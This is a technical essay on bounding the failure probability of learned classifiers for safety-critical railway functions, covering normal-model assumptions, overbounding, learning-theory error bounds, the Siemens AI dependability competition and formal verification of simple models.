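In practice the developers have to estimate the means and standard deviations from samples, and the estimates may be off. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a confidence limit, choosing the side that makes the errors larger. Suppose n red signals have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The upper limit for the standard deviation is

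s × √((n − 1)/χ²),

where χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below with probability γ. For the mean, the paper's text and its formulas disagree. The text asks for an upper limit for the left class and a lower limit for the right class, but the printed formulas have the opposite signs. The text has the unfavourable direction, because red signals with a higher mean lie closer to the threshold. The correct limit for red is therefore

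m + t × s/√n,

where t is the value that a Student t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability γ.

Each limit is wrong with probability γ. Braband and Schäbe therefore count α + 2γ against the failure budget, which in effect assumes that the component always fails if either limit is wrong. They point out that reading γ as the probability of a wrong limit is a Bayesian interpretation and requires a suitable prior.

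For SIL 1, they suggest splitting the algorithm's share of 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. Suppose 1,000 red signals have an average greenness of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. The upper limits are then 20.14 for the mean and 2.11 for the standard deviation. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.96 standard deviations with probability 0.025, so the threshold must be at least 20.14 + 1.96 × 2.11, about 24.3.

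### SIL 4 from a thousand measurements

Braband and Schäbe leave the calculation for SIL 4 to the reader. The algorithm's share of 0.00005 splits in the same proportions into α = 0.000025 and γ = 0.0000125. With the same 1,000 red signals, the upper limits rise to 20.27 and 2.21. The tail probability α now requires 4.06 standard deviations, so the threshold moves to about 29.2, which is 4.61 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. The required distance depends on the sample size as follows.

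| Red signals measured | Distance for SIL 1 | Distance for SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.56 | 6.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 4.22 |
| Mean and standard deviation known exactly | 1.96 | 4.06 |

Failure-free testing would need 60,000 red signals to support the same 0.00005, whereas 1,000 measurements are enough under the normal assumption. This comparison understates the difference, because the 60,000 tests give only 95% confidence, and the remaining 5% chance that the bound is wrong is not counted in the 0.00005. If the developers counted it as Braband and Schäbe do, allotting half of the 0.00005 to the failure probability and half to the chance of a wrong bound, they would need about 424,000 failure-free tests.

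It does not make the two colours easier to tell apart. If green signals average 34, also with a standard deviation of 2, a train using a threshold of 29.2 brakes at fewer than 1% of them. If they average 30, it brakes at about 35%. The railway would then need a better measurement to make the component both safe and usable.

### Where the data end

The largest of 1,000 normal measurements typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The SIL 4 threshold is at 4.6, so the developers have no measurements near it. They know how often red signals cross the threshold only if the measurements still follow the normal curve that far from the mean.

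Other bell-shaped curves fall more slowly than the normal distribution. At 4.61 standard deviations, a normal distribution puts about 2 cases in a million beyond the threshold. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts about 234 in a million there, more than four times the algorithm's whole budget. A statistical test on 1,000 measurements would usually detect a logistic distribution, because it also differs from the normal one in the middle, but no test on those data can detect a departure from normality that begins beyond the range of the sample.

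Rare conditions are a greater danger. Suppose that in one red signal out of 1,000, low sun strikes the lens and pushes the greenness to 36. A sample of 1,000 red signals contains no such case 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Those data would look normal, and the calculation would support SIL 4. In service, the component would misread every red signal in low sun, so its failure probability would be 0.001, 20 times its share of the budget.

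Even a sample that includes a low-sun signal may not help. If the developers leave the reading of 36 in the data, the estimated standard deviation rises only from 2 to 2.06. The threshold moves from 29.2 to 29.5, and the component still misreads the signal. If they remove the reading as an outlier, the threshold stays at 29.2. To correct the error, they have to recognise the reading as evidence of a separate condition and model that condition from one measurement.

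The developers could try to rule out such conditions by collecting more data. But to have a 95% chance of seeing at least once a condition that affects one red signal in 20,000, which would use up the whole 0.00005, they would need about 60,000 red signals, the same number that failure-free testing required. The saving in data therefore comes from knowing that no important condition is missing, and the developers have to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the sample, such as the optics of the camera or long experience with the line.

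A formula for a related problem shows how a safety case could charge for missing conditions. It comes from Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, who consider a component that sometimes receives inputs from outside its intended scope, for example a German stop-sign reader that crosses into France. If p_out is the probability of such an input and p_test the failure probability that tests support within the scope, the total failure probability is at most

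p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out.

The formula assumes that the component fails on every input from outside, since nobody can test those inputs representatively. In the stop-sign example, the target failure probability is 0.002. If p_out is 0.0005, the tests have to support 0.0015 instead. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually cannot provide p_out, so experts have to estimate it pessimistically. For the signal reader, p_out would be the probability of conditions missing from the data model, and it would use up the whole SIL 4 budget unless it were well below 0.00005. An expert would have to defend the claim that fewer than one red signal in 20,000 appears in such conditions.

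### Bell curves made deliberately too wide

Aviation engineers have dealt with unreliable tails for decades, because aircraft that navigate by satellite need a trustworthy limit on their position error. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical satellite-ranging errors may follow a normal curve well in the middle, but that errors beyond two or three standard deviations occur more often than the curve predicts. Engineers therefore replace the best-fitting curve with an overbound, a normal curve widened until, at every distance from the centre, it gives at least as high a probability of a larger error as the data do. If each separate error has an overbound, engineers can combine these into an overbound for the total error, provided the shapes of the curves meet certain conditions.

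Overbounding addresses the objection that no model is exactly correct, since an overbound can be inexact as long as it errs in the safe direction. The drawback is unnecessary caution. Li and colleagues reduce it by using a normal curve for the tails and a different curve for the middle. On asymmetric real-world errors, this lowered the average limit on vertical position error by 21% and 47% compared with two established methods. For the signal reader, a wider curve for red would mean a higher threshold and more needless braking at green.

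An overbound has to start from data or from knowledge of the tail. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, train a neural network that sets the width of the curve according to the circumstances. They warn that a model fitted in the usual way is not guaranteed to be conservative in the tails unless developers enforce this during training. Their own guarantee covers a finite list of quantiles, and they need three further assumptions to extend it to the values in between. A railway with 1,000 measurements cannot usefully estimate the value exceeded at one red signal in 20,000. It could widen the curve to cover all its measurements, but it would still be guessing how the component behaves in low sun.

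### Assuming a normal score

Most real components take more than one measurement. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) adapts the calculation to classifiers that combine many inputs into a single score and choose the class by whether the score is above or below zero. In a linear support vector machine, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Günther and Liggesmeyer assume that this score follows a normal distribution within a class, but the inputs need not.

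That is a weaker assumption than Braband and Schäbe's. It holds exactly if the inputs are jointly normal. It can also hold roughly when they aren't, because a sum of many weakly related terms tends towards a normal distribution, though this tendency is weakest in the tails. Both arguments rely on the model being linear. A neural network can turn normal inputs into scores with almost any distribution, so its developers could test the scores for normality but would have no theoretical reason to expect it. This is one advantage of restricting the model class, but it depends on the inputs being jointly normal or only weakly related.

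The bound resembles α + 2γ. If γ is the chance that the limit for the mean is wrong, η the chance that the limit for the standard deviation is wrong, and P the failure probability calculated from the two limits, the bound is

P(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γ + η − γη.

A computer searches for the γ and η that minimize this quantity. Günther and Liggesmeyer call the result an estimated upper bound because one step replaces an expected value with the value from the observed sample, so the bound is no longer mathematically guaranteed. When they simulated scores that satisfied the normality assumption, the bound fell below the true failure probability in about six cases per million.

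They then trained a linear support vector machine on simulated two-dimensional data and recalculated the bound as they added test points.

| Test points | Upper bound | Rate from the fitted normal curve | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 250 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The bound falls steadily, but assuming a normal score helps less than the SIL 4 example might suggest. The observed rate at 300 points corresponds to 16 errors. A bound based on that count alone, with the same allowance for the chance of being wrong, is about 0.10. The normality assumption lowers it by roughly a fifth.

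Assuming normality did not improve the bound on the failure probability for real breast cancer data from Wisconsin. Günther and Liggesmeyer used 683 tissue samples with nine features each, with half of each class for training and half for testing. The classifier misjudged 1 of 120 malignant samples and 10 of 222 benign ones. The malignant scores passed a test for normality, and the normal model gave an upper bound of 0.064 on the probability of missing a cancer. Counting the single error, with the same allowance for uncertainty, also gives about 0.064.

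Both results occur because the classes are close to the threshold. The mean of the fitted curve for the malignant samples is 2.15 standard deviations from the threshold, so errors are common enough to count. The normal assumption saves a lot of testing only when the classes are so far apart that a test of ordinary size contains no errors, and the estimate then depends entirely on the tail of the curve.

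The benign scores failed the normality test. The formula still produced a bound for them, 0.075, which looks plausible because it is above the observed error rate of 0.045. But Günther and Liggesmeyer call the bound unreliable and say that the method fails when the score is not normally distributed. They leave open how close to normal a score has to be, how strict the normality test should be, and how many real applications would pass. Even passing is weak evidence of normality, because a test on 120 samples can detect a distribution that is clearly lopsided or has several large outliers, but not one that departs from normal only once in 1,000 cases.

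### Models that engineers already accept

Safety engineers routinely rely on idealised models. Braband and Schäbe argued in 2022 that safety proofs for data transmission and computer architectures succeed only because someone found a sensible model. Three established models show what a sensible model needs.

Engineers model data transmission with the binary symmetric channel, in which noise flips each bit independently with the same probability. Real noise comes in bursts, so the model is not exact. If noise scrambles a message completely, a 32-bit checksum fails to detect the error with probability 2⁻³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers design the checksum themselves, and for a well-chosen one this value is an upper limit for every flip probability up to one half, so they don't need to know how noisy the line is. A learned component has no comparable limit, because an unfavourable mixture of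 pictures can raise its failure probability to 1.

The Arrhenius equation describes how chemical processes speed up with temperature, and reliability engineers use it to predict how long electronic parts will last. With a typical activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours in an oven at the higher temperature are equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use at the lower one. This extrapolates well beyond the observed data, as does the step from 3.2 to 4.6 standard deviations, but it has a basis in chemistry, and engineers can check it by testing at several temperatures. Developers can test a signal reader in thick fog, but no known law converts its failure rate there into a rate for clear air.

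Markov models describe a system that moves between states such as "both channels working" and "one channel failed". If each of two channels fails at a rate λ and repairs happen at a rate μ, both are down together about 2λ²/μ times per hour. With one failure per channel in 100,000 hours and repairs that take ten hours, this gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody could measure a rate that low directly, but engineers can measure λ and μ. They also know that the model underestimates the rate because one cause may disable both channels, so they add an allowance for this. If 2% of failures affected both channels, the rate would be about 100 times higher.

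BMW used this kind of reasoning for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which includes learned components and works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the statistical framework behind its regulatory approval. They call the approach "gray-box" because engineers model how the parts of the system interact and measure how often each part fails. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to react is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

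The calculated failure probability depends on the sensors failing independently, just as the signal reader's depended on the normal curve, and this assumption can be wrong in the same way. If one encounter in 10,000 blinded two sensors at once, the failure probability would be about ten times higher than calculated, and 1,000 encounters would contain no such case 90% of the time. But independence is better supported than the normal curve was, because a camera, a radar and a laser scanner work on different physical principles, and the framework includes a separate analysis of how their failures depend on one another. An assessor can also consider which conditions would blind two of them and arrange a test, whereas it is much harder to think of a test for whether lamp colours still follow the normal curve at 4.6 standard deviations.

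### Pearl and the process behind the data

Braband and Schäbe support their case with Judea Pearl's demand for a model of the process that generates the data. Pearl makes this demand for causal questions, such as how well a drug works in a given population or whether an employer discriminates. He writes that such questions cannot be answered from the data alone, or even from the probability distributions that govern the data.

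The share of red signals that a frozen component misreads on an unchanged line depends only on how often each kind of picture occurs and what the component does with it. A large enough representative sample gives this share without any causal account of how the pictures come about. Pearl's argument therefore does not show that the model-oriented route is necessary for this number, and the case for that route has to rest on the size of the sample needed.

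Pearl's argument applies once something changes. A railway may want to know how the failure rate will change if it replaces filament lamps with LEDs or moves the camera half a metre lower. Old pictures can't answer that, however many there are, and neither can a fitted normal distribution, because it describes how greenness varies but not why. A model that meets Pearl's demand would calculate greenness from the lamp's spectrum, the dirt on the lens, the angle of the sun and the camera's response. It would also give engineers a reason to expect trouble in low sun before it appeared in any sample. Braband and Schäbe remark that proofs will be easier for sensor data with a known physical structure, which points towards this kind of model, but their example with a normal distribution doesn't provide one.

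### Whether the calculation fits existing standards

Braband and Schäbe's practical argument for the model-oriented route is that developers could follow it under existing standards, EN 50129 for railway signalling and the general IEC 61508. This is right in one respect, because assessors under these standards are used to checking a disclosed formula, its assumptions and the resulting failure rate, and the calculation for the signal reader has that form.

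Existing standards apply failure-probability targets only to random faults. Kläs and colleagues recommend them for learned components too, because remaining software faults also contribute to a safety function's real failure rate, and in learned components such faults are likely and measurable. The argument is reasonable, but an assessor has to accept it as an extension of the standards.

The car industry's experience suggests that the extension is considerable. Werling and colleagues found that under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, developers are expected to correct every error they identify. A system that detects pedestrians will always miss a few, so it can't meet that expectation. BMW obtained its approval by adding its own statistical methods, and Werling and colleagues say that existing standards alone are not enough to validate a car at this level of automation.

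A standard also settles which simplifications everyone may make, so two engineers who calculate the failure rate of a pair of relays will use much the same model and get similar answers. If they were instead given the same 1,000 lamp readings, they could choose a normal curve, a logistic curve or an overbound, and their failure probabilities could differ by a factor of 100. Braband and Schäbe saw that the choice of assumptions was unsolved, and they ended their 2020 paper with a challenge. Suppose a developer has a set of two-dimensional points in two classes and doesn't know where they came from. Under which assumptions can the developer make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, and how could anyone check those assumptions in practice? If nobody could answer, they wrote, at least some classes of algorithm would be unusable for safety. Siemens later set the problem as a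 student competition.

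## Model complexity and error bounds: theory and a competition that tested it

Statistical learning theory offers an answer to this challenge that needs no bell curve. It assumes only that the training points and all future points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which nobody has to know. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed its central results around 1970. They bound a classifier's true error, the probability that it misclassifies the next point, in the form

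true error ≤ observed error on the training data + complexity term.

The complexity term grows with the richness of the model class and shrinks as the number of data points rises. It is necessary because training searches for a function that fits the sample. A rich enough class can fit any sample, even one with random labels, so a perfect fit alone is no evidence that the function will predict the next point correctly.

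### The VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured the richness of a class of functions by its VC dimension, h. This is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, for every way of colouring each point red or green, some function in the class separates the colours.

For straight lines in the plane, h is 3. A line can produce all eight colourings of three points that don't lie on one line. With four points, at least one colouring is always impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

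For n training points and confidence 1 − δ, Vapnik's general bound is

true error ≤ observed error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n].

A faster bound applies if the classes are separable, meaning that some function in the model class makes no mistakes at all, and training finds a function with no errors on the sample:

true error ≤ 2(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(2/δ)) / (n ln 2).

Other versions have slightly different constants. The important difference between these two bounds is the square root. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the general bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many points, while cutting the faster bound to a tenth takes only ten times as many.

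### What 10,000 points can show

Suppose a straight-line classifier, about the simplest useful kind, fits 10,000 points without an error. With h = 3 and 95% confidence, the numerator in the general bound is 33.8, so the bound is √(33.8/10,000), or 5.8%. The faster bound gives 0.96%. Both are far above a target of 0.1%.

A network with two inputs and one intermediate layer of 250 units has 1,000 parameters, because each unit has two input weights, an offset and an output weight. Mathematicians rarely know a network's exact VC dimension, but a common rule of thumb is that it equals the number of parameters.

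| Classifier with no training errors | General bound, 10,000 points | Separable bound, 10,000 points | Points needed for 0.1%, general | Points needed for 0.1%, separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, h = 3 | 5.8% | 0.96% | 60 million | 117,000 |
| Network, h = 1,000 | 63% | over 100% | 18 billion | 35 million |

Tossing a coin gives an error of 50%, so neither bound for the network says anything useful. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

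The theory explains why developers can't just pick the richest class. Braband and Schäbe cite a theorem that a network with one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough units, and they suggest using such a network. Each extra unit may bring the network closer to the true boundary, but it also adds parameters and so increases the complexity term. In 2022 they asked for a method that is flexible enough to approximate the true decision function but still avoids overfitting, which is fitting accidents of the sample.

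### A held-out test ignores the model class

When developers use the same data for training and for the bound, the line needs about 300 times fewer points than the network, which seems to favour restricting the model class. If they instead hold back 3,000 points and the frozen classifier gets all of them right, the 3/n rule gives the same 0.1% bound for the line, the network, and even a network with a billion parameters.

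The complexity term accounts for the search through the model class during training. A held-out test evaluates one function that was fixed before anyone looked at the test points, so its error bound needs no such term. The main objection to restricting model types on statistical grounds is that a smaller class does not improve the bound when there is enough labelled data for a held-out test.

A VC bound holds for every function in the class at once, so it remains valid however many candidates developers compare. This is an advantage over a held-out test set, which can mislead developers who reuse it. But they can correct for reuse with a modest number of extra test points. If developers try M candidates on the same n test points and one makes no errors, the bound on its error rate is (ln M + ln 20)/n instead of ln 20/n. For 20 candidates that is about 6/n, so 6,000 test points are enough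 for a bound of 0.1%.

### What a narrower class can still add

A narrower class of models can make the classifier itself better when data are scarce. Suppose a straight line separates the colours perfectly, and developers train a linear support vector machine, which picks the line with the widest gap between the colours. The two or three training points nearest the line normally fix its position. Retraining without any other point would give the same line, which would classify the removed point correctly. So if developers removed each of n + 1 points in turn and retrained, at most three of the removed points could be misclassified. The true error after training on n points, averaged over possible samples, is therefore at most 3/(n + 1), or 0.03% for 10,000 points.

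This is one of the provable properties that could give support vector machines an advantage. It also leads to a bound with 95% confidence, because there are only about 1.7 × 10¹¹ ways to choose three points out of 10,000, and the resulting line has to classify the remaining 9,997 correctly. The bound is

(ln(number of choices) + ln 20) / (n − 3),

which comes to 0.29%, about a third of the VC bound. Reaching 0.1% takes about 32,000 points. That is still ten times as many as a held-out test needs, but the held-out test works only if the classifier is already good enough to pass it.

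All of this depends on the true boundary being straight. If it curves so much that the best line misclassifies 2% of points, more data will bring the true error towards 2% but not below it. Restricting the model class therefore requires some prior knowledge of the boundary.

Restricting model types also has non-statistical benefits. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, argue that explanations produced after training only represent a model's reasoning and can mislead, for instance when the model's inputs are correlated. They think the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a linear model or a decision tree. An assessor who can read the model's decision rule may spot a mistake it would make in a situation the test didn't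 include.

### Newer bounds for large networks

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) confirms that bounds based on VC dimension, such as Vapnik's, are often vacuous for modern networks, largely because the networks have so many parameters. Many newer bounds are PAC-Bayes bounds. The developer assigns a prior weight to every possible classifier before seeing the data, and the bound is looser if the chosen classifier has a low weight. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the prior gives more weight to classifiers with short descriptions, so a huge network can get a good bound if it compresses well.

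In the simplest version, a classifier that takes b bits to describe and makes no errors on n training points has a true error of at most

(b ln 2 + ln 20) / n

with 95% confidence. To reach 0.1% with 10,000 points, the description may be only ten bits long. Ten bits can pick one classifier from a list of about 1,000 drawn up in advance, which is a long way from describing a network.

The published bounds for real networks are correspondingly loose. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a 2022 method bounded the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, at 40.9% on ImageNet photos. That is an achievement, since guessing among the 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but it is about 400 times the 0.1% target. For language models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that earlier bounds of this kind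 required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which severely degrades its performance.

The number of parameters is a poor reason for ruling a model out, because a bigger model need not have a worse error bound. *Requential Coding* (2026) compares language models of different sizes, each trained once on the same two billion tokens (pieces of words), and finds that the bounds improve as the models grow. The description length per parameter falls steadily with size, and if the trend continues, the guaranteed gap between observed and true error will shrink to zero.

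Even with the gap closed, the observed error remains. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, and that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions. At 99% accuracy, the observed error is 1%, which is ten times the target even without a complexity term.

The newer bounds could help where labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for example, calculates its bounds without held-out data. A railway that can set aside 3,000 labelled examples doesn't need bounds of this kind.

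### The Siemens competition

In 2021 Siemens turned Braband and Schäbe's challenge into a competition for student teams. Siemens described it as a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor secretly chooses a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution, then draws points from that distribution and labels each one red if it falls in S and green otherwise. The safety expert sees only the labelled points and has to train a classifier and give an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point. Labelling a red point green is the dangerous mistake.

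The task removed most of the difficulties of real data. Every label was correct, the colours did not overlap, and the points were drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Siemens set a target of 1 in 1,000 and said safety-critical uses would need much lower figures. The teams had to list all their assumptions, explain how to check them in practice, and outline how the method would extend to more than two measurements. They received three data sets and later had to label a further set of points for each, so that the jury could check their bounds. The call for entries, Siemens Mobility's *Artificial Intelligence Dependability Assessment* (2021), offered €10,000 in prizes.

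Students from 18 universities in 15 countries sent in 32 entries. Braband, who was on the jury, published the results in German and English in 2022. The two versions give different sizes for the data, from 1,000 to 50,000 points in the German and from 1,000 to 10,000 in the English.

No team gave a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half the cases, the classifier did worse on the jury's validation data than the team had estimated. A few teams met the target in practice or came close, but some of these did so only by stopping at an unacceptable number of green signals. Support vector machines and neural networks both produced very good results, and no type of model had a clear advantage. Braband suggested that the problem may have been too simple to show a difference between them. The competition gives no evidence that restricting the model type makes a classifier safer,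 and only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Three published attempts

Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility's AI Dependability Assessment Challenge* reproduces the summary of an entry from RWTH Aachen University. The team trained a neural network with a loss function that penalised dangerous mistakes more heavily, and the classifier gave the safer answer whenever its confidence was below a threshold. The team estimated bounds on the misclassification rate of 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45% for the three data sets, which are between 54 and 152 times the target. They called these bounds reliable "though not guaranteed".

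Deutschmann and Timpl, in *dependable classification*, describe an entry from Graz University of Technology. They used a neural network and proved for individual points that small changes to the input would not change the output. Such a proof shows that the classifier is stable near a point, but not that its answer there is right.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, make this point with a classifier that labels every picture "dogs", which is perfectly stable but useless. They use the Siemens data as their running example. Co-author Wei Huang won the prize for the most original approach (University of Liverpool, *Computer Science PhD student scoops Siemens ‘AI Dependability*, 2021).

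Their method divides the unit square into 250 × 250 cells. For each cell, they estimate how likely a new point is to land there and how often the network misclassifies random points inside it. They multiply these two numbers for each cell and add up the results to get the overall failure probability. To know what counts as a mistake, they need a true colour for each cell. If a cell contains labelled points of only one colour, it gets that colour. If it contains both colours, they assume that the network is always wrong there. If it contains no labelled points, they take the network's majority answer on the random test points in that cell as the truth.

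The network misclassified 0.05% of its training points and 1.8% of its test points, but the method put an upper bound of 0.49% on its error rate, with 97.5% confidence. That bound is five times the target and well below the error rate Zhao and colleagues had measured. On a test set of 1,000 points, for example, the network would make 18 mistakes, while an error rate of 0.49% would produce about five.

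The empty cells are a likely cause. The 62,500 cells outnumber the points in even the largest data set, so many must be empty. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell near the boundary, the method takes the network's own vote as the true colour and records no mistake. Results on two further data sets fit this explanation. On one with sparse points, the test error was 8% and the bound was 0.83%. On a denser one, the figures were much closer, at 0.79% and 0.53%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that voting is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. They attribute the low result to the network's stability around known points.

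The bound may also be miscalculated. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate of 0.489%, but the printed bound matches adding 1.96 times the number listed as the variance. If that number is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The method also assumes that points of different colours lie at least some minimum distance apart. Zhao and colleagues estimate this distance from the closest red and green points in the sample. But if points can fall anywhere in the square, red and green points can lie arbitrarily close together on either side of the boundary, and the estimated distance then depends only on the number of points in the sample. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method scales badly. With 250 divisions per measurement, three measurements produce 15.6 million cells.

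### Why the entries missed the target

With the smallest data set, which had 1,000 points, no team could have made a successful argument at 95% confidence without further assumptions. If a patch of the square receives 0.3% of all points, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of missing it entirely, and the data then give no evidence of which colour belongs there. Even if a team had been able to use all 1,000 points as a held-out test and had found no errors, the bound on the error rate would have been 0.3%.

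For the larger sets, the classifiers' actual error was a bigger obstacle than the bound. If points are spread evenly over the square and the boundary is as long as one of its sides, a classifier that copies the colour of the nearest training point will be wrong on about 0.32/√n of new points, because their nearest training point lies across the boundary. That is 1% with 1,000 training points, 0.32% with 10,000 and 0.14% with 50,000. Methods that exploit a smooth boundary can do better, but most mistakes will still occur in the narrow strip where the training points don't determine the colour.

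Developers can give up that strip. Under the same conditions, they could train on 4,000 of 10,000 points and hold back 6,000, of which about 3,000 would be red. If the classifier answered green only when no red training point lay within a distance of 0.03, it would misread roughly one red point in 25,000. It would then have almost a 90% chance of getting all 3,000 held-out reds right, which would give the required bound of 0.1%. It would also stop needlessly at between 4% and 5% of green points. The real data sets may have had harder boundaries, and the jury might have considered this too many needless stops. But the calculation suggests that the target was achievable with 10,000 clean points.

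Some teams also made the task harder for themselves. Braband noted that many chose confidence levels well above 95%, which raises the bound. At 99.9%, an error-free test gives a bound of 6.9/n instead of 3/n. Some teams did not use the fact that the colours were separable, so they gave up the learning-theory bound that shrinks faster as n grows.

The estimates that proved too low are more worrying than the ones that were too high. A valid 95% bound should fail about one time in 20, so one or two of the 32 entries should fail on each data set. Some teams may have submitted something closer to a best guess, which would be too low about half the time. Braband also found that teams had often been careless about assumptions such as independence. These problems arose even with clean data and known rules, so an assessor would have good reason to distrust similar estimates for real pictures.

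### The square-root claim

Braband attributed the weak results to the form of the bounds. He wrote that they all add a term for complexity and confidence to the observed error, and that this term shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, even if validation produces no errors. Reducing it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many data points. He concluded that proving a classifier safe without further assumptions seems hopeless, at least for high safety requirements.

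The claim holds for the general VC bound but not for an error-free held-out test. The 3/n rule, which Braband and Schäbe had themselves given earlier that year, gives a bound that is inversely proportional to the sample size. After 3,000 error-free tests, that bound is 0.1%, while Hoeffding's inequality, which contains a square root, gives 2.2%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it has to cover classifiers with any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

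Braband also specified that the observed error in his formula must come from validation, not training. That is sound advice, but the complexity term is unnecessary if the validation points played no part in training or choosing the classifier.

When a classifier makes errors at a steady rate, however, the margin between the observed rate and the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes about four times as many tests. The margin hardly matters for a classifier that misclassifies 1.8% of points, because no amount of testing will bring the bound down to 0.1%.

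### How far the result supports domain assumptions

Braband concluded that developers need assumptions about the application, and that standards should then specify which assumptions are acceptable. He is right about demanding targets, but the 3/n rule is enough to show this, since few railway applications can supply the millions of labelled cases that a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ requires. At the competition's target of 10⁻³, a few thousand held-out points would suffice.

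The competition could not show whether domain assumptions solve the problem, because the data points had no physical meaning and Siemens has not published how it generated them. Siemens had said at the outset that the problem probably could not be solved satisfactorily without other assumptions, so the failure of teams that made none was more or less expected. Braband observed that almost all the teams avoided even a seemingly obvious assumption that they could have checked with a statistical test, such as that the points in one data set were evenly spread.

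A team that knew only that the spread was even could work out how much a misclassified area adds to the error rate, but not where the true boundary runs. It would also need some knowledge of the boundary, which on a real railway could come from physics. If the lamp's filter and the camera's response guaranteed that red signals always measure above 0.7 on some scale of redness and green ones always below 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would never misread a signal. The developers would need no labelled points to prove this, but they would have to show that the guarantee holds for old lamps, dirty lenses and low sun.

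## Which model classes allow proofs over all inputs

Because the redness threshold is 0.5, anyone can see that the component reports red for every measurement between 0.7 and 1. This is a very simple case of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For more complicated functions, developers use a program called a verifier to search for the proof. How hard that search is depends on the model class, so developers have a reason to restrict model types even when they have plenty of test data.

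### What a proof covers

The property to prove usually has the form

for every x in R, F(x) is in S,

where R is a region of inputs and S is the set of safe outputs. Suppose the signal reader takes two measurements, redness and brightness, each between 0 and 1. R could contain every pair with a redness of at least 0.7, and S only the answer "red". The verifier tries either to prove the property or to find a counterexample, an input in R with an unsafe output. After 3,000 clean tests, one red signal in 1,000 might still be misread. After a proof, no input in R can be.

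The proof shows that the component reports red whenever the redness is at least 0.7, but not that a red lamp with a faded lens will measure at least 0.7. In the formula that Kläs and colleagues use for inputs outside the intended scope, the proof reduces p_test to zero, so the total failure probability is at most p_out, the share of red signals that measure less than 0.7. To show that p_out is below 0.00005, developers would still need about 60,000 measurements of red signals, all of them inside R. But these measurements do not depend on the classifier, so they remain valid after retraining, and developers only have to repeat the proof, which a computer can do.

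Often nobody can describe R for the whole task. Developers then choose one input and let R be all inputs within a small distance k of it. If the component gives the same answer throughout this neighbourhood, it is locally robust at that input.

### Linear models and single trees

A linear model needs no search. Suppose the component reports red when the score

4 × redness − brightness − 1.5

is positive. The score is lowest where redness is as low as R allows and brightness as high, because the first weight is positive and the second negative. At a redness of 0.7 and a brightness of 1 the score is 0.3, so it is positive everywhere in R. With a thousand measurements the calculation would have a thousand terms, but it would still be a single sum.

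Local robustness is just as easy to prove. At a redness of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.5, the score is 1.2. If each measurement may change by at most k, the score can fall by at most 5k, since the sizes of the weights add up to 5, so the answer cannot change if k is below 0.24.

These shortcuts apply to a support vector machine only if its boundary is straight. With a nonlinear kernel, the score is usually a sum of many overlapping bumps, some positive and some negative, and its lowest point may be hard to find. Braband and Schäbe's suggestion that support vector machines have provable properties is therefore more convincing for linear ones.

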